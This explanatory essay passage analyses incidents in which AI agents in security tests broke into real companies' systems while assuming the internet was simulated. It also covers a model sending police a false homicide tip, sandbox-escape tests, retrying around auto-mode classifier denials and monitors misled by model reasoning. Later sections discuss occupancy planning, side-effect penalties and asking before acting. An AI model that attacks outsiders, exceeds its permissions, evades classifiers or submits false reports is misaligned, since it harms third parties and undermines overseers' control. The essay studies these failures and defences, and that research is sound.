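In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped without being told to. The September replays weakened this evidence. When restarted at the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

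How bad that is depends on whether the model is equally likely to stop in each stretch of ten actions, regardless of what it did before. If so, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time, since $1-0.945^{10}\approx0.43$. If instead a run that continues once nearly always continues again, most runs would never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

This model had at least tried to work out whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It reached the wrong answer, and when the researchers replayed this stretch, it did so again 75% of the time.

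Letting the model end a broken task without penalty had a large effect. After the researchers changed the instructions to allow this, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its assigned target was gone. In the formula, the change lowers what the agent loses by stopping. It worked less well once the model was already debating whether the internet was real, and the model then gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

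### How much the misconfiguration explains

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems and why they initially thought those systems were unlikely to be real. It doesn't explain why they kept thinking so, or why Opus 4.7 continued even though it didn't think so. A separate case makes it even harder to blame the setup alone. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access this time, and that nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. That appears to leave one among the 79 runs with all the other models.

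Training may have contributed to the models' tendency to assume they are in a simulation. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, so the assumption is usually correct during training. A probability that is well calibrated in training can be badly wrong elsewhere, as can happen when a pedestrian classifier is used on a busier road. Mythos 5 also excused reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training episodes on the grounds that nothing was real.

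Anthropic found no single cause, but it now regrets leaving some tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5. These tasks were impossible to complete, and the model was rewarded for accepting this. Anthropic left them out partly because it feared they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

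The wording of the prompts probably mattered too. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction applies whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings. If the old wording is false, the agent starts with a wrong estimate of how likely it is to have internet access.

### A harmful action that no rule called destructive

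An agent can also misjudge what its action will do on a website it knows is real. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page mentioned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model used the form to report that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

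Submitting a form deletes nothing, so an agent that thinks of destruction as lost data could reasonably classify it as harmless. The tip could have harmed investigators, who might have spent time on it, and anyone it led them to suspect. The police said it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and several similar cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. That seems right about the outcome, which was partly due to the spam filter.

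### Rating tool calls before they run

Developers can have separate software rate the risk of each tool call before it runs. A simple version rates only the type of action, with reading a file as low risk and deleting one as high. It gives deleting a scratch file the same rating as deleting a customer database. It would also have allowed the police tip if it rated form submissions as harmless. A better version also considers the target, but it then has to work out what the action would affect, as the agent does, often from the same text.

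Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an "auto mode" of this second kind. A classifier checks every proposed action that no rule already permits. If it denies an action, the agent learns the reason and can try something else, and after three denials in a row the tool asks the user. Anthropic ran this classifier on the records of the first three incidents, along with a monitor that normally reviews records afterwards:

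| Model | Actions auto mode would have denied | Actions the later monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | about 1%, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | about 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | none without the model's reasoning |

Many of the actions in these runs were probably harmless by themselves, and one denial at the right moment can be enough to prevent harm, so the remaining 34%, 45% and 93% are not miss rates. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action. Retrying, like searching among many paths, makes it more likely that the classifier will let a harmful action through. If a classifier misses 20% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 49% of the time. However, Anthropic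 saw only simple variations in a limited number of replays, and it expects auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5.

Auto mode did badly on the internal research model because its classifier has instructions to allow legitimate capture-the-flag work, and this run looked like that. The classifier therefore mistook real systems for part of an exercise, as the agent had.

The later monitor had a similar weakness with Mythos 5, concluding from the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor raised the share of flagged actions from about 1% to about 50%. But the internal research model's reasoning revealed the harm, because the model eventually wrote down what it had done. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on a warning from either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

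Testers avoid the strictest filter because it raises false alarms. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, since they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record and a single flag ends a session. However, they reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the model had done anything. They would have stopped a properly isolated exercise just as quickly, so this result is not evidence that they can tell a real target from a simulated one.

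Destructive mistakes are rare in ordinary work, so most of the tool calls a classifier stops can be harmless, as with rare violations in content moderation. For example, one call in a thousand might destroy something valuable, and the classifier might catch 80% of these and wrongly stop 0.5% of the rest. A user who has to confirm each stopped call would then see about six false alarms for every real danger, and may start approving calls out of habit. Any destructive calls approved this way add to those the classifier misses.

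### Testing agents' judgment in simulations

After the incidents, Anthropic built tests to measure how often its models do such things. One is a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Another consists of ordinary software and data tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it runs. The results for seven of the models were:

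| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second test shows that models can have this problem even without instructions to attack something. It also shows how much a model's ranking depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the exercises. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the company's own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

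A third test imitated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This fits the idea that training can make an agent value finishing its task more than avoiding harm to outsiders.

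These tests can't establish what an agent would do to a real system, because their systems are simulated and the models often noticed. In every run with a severely harmful action in the faulty exercise, the model treated something as fake in its reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of these runs and only the people or organizations in the other 24%. Because the model was right, an agent that would stop at once on a real system can get the same score as one that calls every system simulated. The testing software is also designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

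Replaying the real incidents with newer models avoids part of this problem, because the outside systems in the records were real, although much of what the models read still came from the simulated exercises. The researchers restarted each record just before a harmful step and counted how often a model declined to take it:

| Record | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | about 85% |
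| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | about 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | just under 50% | about 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently better than the original models, while Opus 5 was perfect on one record and useless on another. Each replay covered only one turn and continued a history that another model had written, so the figures don't predict how either model would behave over a whole run.

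Newer models may also be getting harder to test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, which looked for internal signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. These signs appeared in 32% of records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the more recent Mythos 5.2. The post objects that Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a low rate of harm in a simulation could mean that the model is careful or that it knows it is being tested.

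Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, advises it to act "as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test. This amounts to a lower limit on $p$ in the formula. With a harm of 100 and a task worth 5, an agent that never lets $p$ fall below 10% would not upload the package, however strongly its reasoning indicated that the internet was simulated.

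## Safeguards that do not need the right label

A system can be careful without the right label by treating a situation as possibly real. A car can also avoid anything solid, or give every unidentified object a minimum harm weight. An agent can avoid closing off options, or find out more before it acts. Each design still has to perceive something, though not necessarily the object's class.

### Avoiding whatever takes up space

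A planner that works from a list of labeled objects gets no information about an object that scores below the detector's cutoff. Occupancy prediction replaces the list with a map of cells around the car and estimates the probability that each will be occupied at several moments in the near future. If the cutoff is 50% and a shape in the road scores 30%, the list omits it, but the map still shows a 30% chance of a collision.

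Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, trained a network to make such maps from lidar, with cells 40 centimeters wide and forecasts up to five seconds ahead. Their planner calculates the safety cost of a trajectory as

$$\sum_t\sum_c\left[w_c\,o_c(t)+w'_c\,\tilde o_c(t)\,v(t)\right]$$

Here $o_c(t)$ is the highest probability that anything of class $c$ will be in the cells the car would cover at time $t$. The second term multiplies the car's speed $v(t)$ by $\tilde o_c(t)$, the same probability with a safety margin around the car, so the car slows down near places that may be occupied. The planner learns the weights $w_c$ and $w'_c$ from recordings of human drivers.

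In simulated scenes where hidden vehicles crossed the car's route without reacting to it, this planner collided in 9.8% of runs, compared with 18.5% for a similar planner that used detected objects and their predicted paths. The planner with the map also drove about 5% slower on average, so part of its advantage may come from caution.

This design still uses labels, represented by the class $c$ in the formula. It has layers for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but none for an object such as a sofa on the road. The test didn't cover this weakness because all the hidden objects were vehicles.

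A fully class-free planner would map space only as occupied or not, and would give every collision the same weight. With such a planner, the Waymo that hit a utility pole could not have assigned the pole the wrong damage score. But the planner would still have to detect that something solid was there and predict where it would go, which is harder without a class. If it assumed that everything might move at walking pace, 1.5 m/s, then each post would block a circle with a radius of 3 meters when planning two seconds ahead, and a row of posts on each side would close a street 6 meters wide. If a collision were unavoidable, the planner would also give hitting a person the same weight as hitting a crate.

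Occupancy networks used to work best in places like those in their training data, with cameras in known positions. *OccAny* (2026) presents a network that maps unfamiliar city scenes from uncalibrated cameras, using a single image, a sequence of images or views all around the car. On two urban datasets, it outperformed general-purpose models of 3D geometry and was competitive with networks trained on the same kind of scene without human labels. The tests measured the map's accuracy, not how many collisions a car avoids by using it. Unfamiliar objects remain a separate research problem, which *ProOOD* (2026) addresses.

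### Braking for nothing

A car that avoids all occupied space may brake for a plastic bag, a cloud of steam, or a shadow that its software mistakes for an object.

The largest official count of needless braking is for Tesla's driver assistance, not occupancy planning itself. NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked unexpectedly. When NHTSA (2026) closed it in June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars and the agency had received 1,182 complaints, about one for every 590 cars. Tesla had 25,731 reports, about one for every 27 cars, though some cars may account for several. The file lists no crashes or injuries. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

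These counts don't separate bags, steam and shadows from other causes, and NHTSA doesn't verify complaints. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that about a third of the slowdowns in the early complaints happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example when a truck was approaching in the distance. An oncoming truck is real and solid, so an occupancy map should include it. The error is more likely in the truck's position or predicted path, which a planner that doesn't use class labels could also get wrong.

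The absence of reported crashes suggests that needless braking by Teslas did far less harm than failing to brake for a person can. That makes Uber's decision to delay emergency braking by a second look even worse. But a Tesla driver can override needless braking by pressing the accelerator, while a driverless car has to detect the mistake itself.

### A minimum weight for unidentified objects

A designer can keep the classes but set a minimum harm weight for anything the classifier can't identify. The car then uses the object's expected weight or the minimum, whichever is higher.

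In the example of the dark shape, let $W$ be the shape's weight and $q$ the chance of a collision from behind if the car brakes. Continuing has an expected harm of $0.9W$ and braking has $0.1W+20q$, so the car brakes when $W$ is above $25q$. Suppose the classifier can't identify the shape but puts the chance of a person at 1%, which gives an expected weight of about 2. The minimum matters most in moderately risky traffic:

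| Chance of a collision from behind | Car brakes if the weight exceeds | No minimum | Minimum of 8 | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | brake | brake | brake |
| 10% | 2.5 | continue | brake | brake |
| 30% | 7.5 | continue | brake | brake |
| 60% | 15 | continue | continue | brake |
| 90% | 22.5 | continue | continue | continue |

If the 1% is right, the minimum raises expected harm whenever it changes the choice. In the third row, braking has an expected harm of 6.2, compared with 1.8 for continuing. The minimum helps only if the classifier's probabilities for strange objects are too low, which is likely when the object belongs to a class the classifier has never learned.

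Setting a minimum weight for unidentified objects amounts to assuming a minimum probability that each one is a person. With weights of 100 for a person and 1 for debris, a minimum of 8 corresponds to a probability of at least 7%. A developer can check the minimum by having people label a sample of objects the classifier failed to identify. If 2% turn out to be people, a minimum of about 3 matches the data, and anything higher is an extra safety margin.

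This caution can become dangerous when the car adds up harm across objects. If 13 unidentified leaves blow across one lane and each gets a weight of 8, their weights total 104, more than that of a pedestrian in the next lane. If the car is as likely to hit each leaf in one lane as the pedestrian in the other, it will steer toward the pedestrian. A designer could prevent this by applying the minimum weight once to the whole group, or by never letting unidentified objects outweigh a recognized person.

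The minimum also doesn't help if the classifier labels a person as debris with high confidence, because the object then counts as identified. Applying the minimum to recognized debris too would protect that person, but in the example's traffic the car would brake hard for every bag.

### Penalizing lost options

Another approach penalizes an agent for changes that close off future possibilities, rather than assigning harm weights to objects. If a robot breaks a vase, no later action can make the vase intact again, whether or not the robot knows what a vase is.

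Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state of the world, $s$, with a baseline state, $s'$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Let $R(s;x)$ be how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate. The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss over all possible states $S$:

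$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

The agent's score at each step is its reward for the task minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The tests used gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The sideways push can't be exactly undone either, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable. For example,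 if the corner push made 60% of states unreachable and the sideways push 5%, the penalties would be 0.60 and 0.05.

The researchers needed to know that the box mattered, even though the agent didn't. They tried a range of values for $\beta$ and kept the one with the best results on a hidden score, which marked the corner as bad. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to look for can't tune the penalty this way.

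*Attainable utility preservation* replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward it could still earn on extra goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then did its best, and let $\varnothing$ be doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

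$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two extra goals by waiting, but only 4 and 8 after some action. The fraction is (6 + 2) / 20, or 0.4, so with $\lambda$ at 0.67 the action loses about 0.27 of its reward.

In one of the gridworlds, a person paced across the agent's path. An ordinary agent walked into the person on its way to the goal, but the agent with the penalty avoided this, although none of its rewards involved people. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough in these experiments. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the run and made all the extra goals unattainable. The fraction was then 1, so the reward for success was $1-\lambda$, which is negative.

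These agents had an accurate description of every square. A real robot would have to perceive what its action had changed. If it mistook a person for a bag, it might predict only that a bag would move a little, so the penalty would be small.

Both measures also need a sensible baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, Krakovna and colleagues' agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this problem but fails in a car moving along a winding road. Doing nothing there would cause a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

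### Trivial changes and reversible cruelty

Many irreversible changes, such as chopping an onion or stepping on a dry leaf, don't matter. A reversible change can still be cruel, as when a robot locks someone in a room for a day and then lets them out. If reachability ignores how long a change takes to undo, locking the door gets no penalty because the robot can unlock it. Taking time into account would add a penalty, but its size would depend on how long the robot took to open the door, not on how much the person suffered.

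The person loses many options while locked in the room, but the penalty doesn't count them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. The paper proposes limiting harm to the recipient first, then letting the agent pursue its objective within that limit. This addresses the locked room, but the agent still has to identify who the recipients are and what harms them.

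*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The penalty is lower for a reaction that produces a little poison than for one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A stronger penalty eventually shuts the plant down, and a weaker one risks a toxic release.

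A designer could weight each state by how much people value it, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. That would fix the problem in the chemical plant example but bring back harm weights. Krakovna later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure of impact that ignores human values is probably impossible. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that tips a bucket of water into a pool. The robot can undo this by refilling the bucket, unless people care about the exact mixture of salts in the original water. Even the list of possible states therefore reflects a judgment about which differences matter.

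The approach seems more practical for AI agents, because software often records which actions can undo others. *POLAR* (2026) uses this information to score tool calls, instead of rating risk only by the type of action. A call gets full credit if another call can reverse it, partial credit if another call can make up for some of the loss, and none if it permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system. For example, making a booking might score 0.8 if canceling it loses a fifth of its value.

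A rule like this gives a score of zero to deleting "orders_test_old" without a backup, whatever the database is called, which is the right warning. It also gives zero to deleting a worthless scratch file. Applying the rule requires knowing whether a backup exists, but not whether the data is live, and the score doesn't show which irreversible deletions matter.

### When another look is worth the delay

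Instead of deciding with a doubtful label, a system can try to improve it. Let $H_a(p)$ be the expected harm of action $a$ when the probability of a person is $p$, and let $p_o$ be the updated probability if another look gives result $o$. The value of looking is the harm of the best action now minus the average harm of the best action afterwards:

$$V=\min_a H_a(p)-\sum_o P(o)\,\min_a H_a(p_o)$$

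Looking is worthwhile if $V$ is greater than the extra harm that the delay causes.

In the first car example, the shape has a 10% chance of being a person, and braking at once has an expected harm of 7.09. With an instant, perfect look, the car would brake for a person, with a harm of 16, and continue past debris, with a harm of 0.9. The expected harm would then be 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.41, which is 4.68 lower than braking at once. A look that recognizes 90% of people and mistakes 5% of debris for people would lower expected harm by 3.7.

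A look that can't change the car's action has no value, however much it improves the label. The value is highest when braking and continuing are almost equally good. It peaks at about 4.9 when the chance of a person is 6.6%, the car's braking threshold. At 1% it is only 0.74, because the car would nearly always continue anyway.

Looking takes time, during which the car gets closer to the shape. Suppose braking later raises the chance of hitting a person from 10% to 25%. The harm of braking for a person then rises to 31, and the average harm becomes 0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.91, still well below 7.09. The delay is worthwhile unless the chance of hitting the person after braking late exceeds about 57%.

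The total does not show how waiting changes who is at risk. With the 25% figure, waiting lowers the expected harm to the people in the car behind from 6 to 0.6, but raises the expected harm to the possible person in the road from 1 to 2.5. A planner that only adds up harm would wait, while one that also considers fairness might brake at once.

Slowing down gently can reduce this conflict. A car at 36 km/h covers half as much road between two camera images as one at 72 km/h, and with the same brakes it needs only a quarter of the distance to stop. It can therefore take more images of the shape before it has to decide. The speed term in Sadat and colleagues' formula favors slowing down without calculating the value of another image.

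### Looking again at mud and mulch

Han, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSemanticHPPC*, built a planner that looks again when it isn't sure whether a robot can drive over the ground. It sorts terrain into safe classes, such as gravel and grass, and unsafe ones, such as water and snow. A point counts as safe only if

$$p_{\text{safe}}-3\sigma\ge 0.9$$

where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the total probability of the safe classes and $\sigma$ measures how much the network's predictions vary between runs. A point with a 95% probability of being safe passes if $\sigma$ is 0.01 but not if it is 0.03. A similar test identifies unsafe points, and the rest are unclear. The network doesn't have to tell gravel from grass, because both are safe.

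If no path is clearly safe, the planner chooses a new viewpoint. It gives priority to viewpoints that are close to the doubtful ground, show many doubtful points and seem likely to reduce the uncertainty. It treats doubtful ground as unsafe when choosing a viewpoint, so the robot doesn't have to cross that ground to get a better look at it. Each look takes a lot of computation because the network analyzes the image 50 times.

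Han and colleagues ran 500 trials on each of two outdoor scenes:

| Extra looks | Library: unsafe path | Library: no path chosen | Park: unsafe path | Park: no path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | none | 66.6% | none |
| 1 | 18.4% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 4.8% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 10.2% | 36.6% | 4.2% |

The first look helped most, raising the share of safe paths from 23.4% to 81.6% at the library and from 33.4% to 54.0% at the park. At the library, later looks helped mainly by showing that no available path was safe. At the park, where water, mud and grass blend together, more than a third of the chosen paths were still unsafe after five looks, so looking again does not guarantee a safe path when the ground is hard to classify from every angle. The images came from real places, but no robot drove the paths.

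These figures also show that judging looks one at a time can make a planner stop too soon. Suppose an unsafe path does 100 units of harm, each look carries a penalty of 3.5 units, and choosing no path carries none. After the first look at the library, a second prevents only 3 units of harm, so a planner that considers only the next look would stop. But three more looks after the first reduce unsafe paths from 18.4% to 6.6%, preventing 11.8 units of harm for a total penalty of 10.5.

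### Trying it on a copy, or asking someone

An AI agent can often test an action on a copy first. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one such method, ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the agent's tools so that researchers can find risky actions without real consequences. The agent doesn't have to know the original's purpose, but the copy has to behave like the original. Deleting a copied database shows whether the command works, but it doesn't show whether a shop still depends on the real one.

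The agent can also make the real action reversible. In the earlier example, deleting "orders_test_old" had an expected harm of 250 for a benefit of 10. Moving it to an archive frees the same disk space. If there is still a 5% chance that the shop needs it, and the interruption before someone restores it does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 5. That is less than the benefit, so archiving the database is worthwhile even though the agent knows no more about it.

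Asking the user is another way to check. Suppose a question takes 1 unit of the user's time and the user knows whether the database is live. The agent then frees the space in 95% of cases, for an average gain of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while leaving the database alone gains nothing. If the user wrongly approves the deletion of a live database 2% of the time, the gain falls to 3.5. At 4% it is negative, and the agent would do better to leave the database alone without asking. As with human review of posts, asking helps only if the person can recognize what the software couldn't.

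The agent must also notice that it should ask, and training it to avoid mistakes doesn't necessarily teach it this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested small language models on tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant. These tasks were not part of the training, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. The result supports earlier research that concluded agents need examples of asking for clarification, but it doesn't show that larger models have the same problem.

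Developers could also set a rule outside the model for when the agent must ask before acting. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high side-effect penalty as a signal to ask for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the agent's reward. Such a rule would stop the agent before it deleted a database that had no backup, even if the agent was certain that the data was worthless. It would also stop the agent before it emptied the trash, unless the developer had made an exception.
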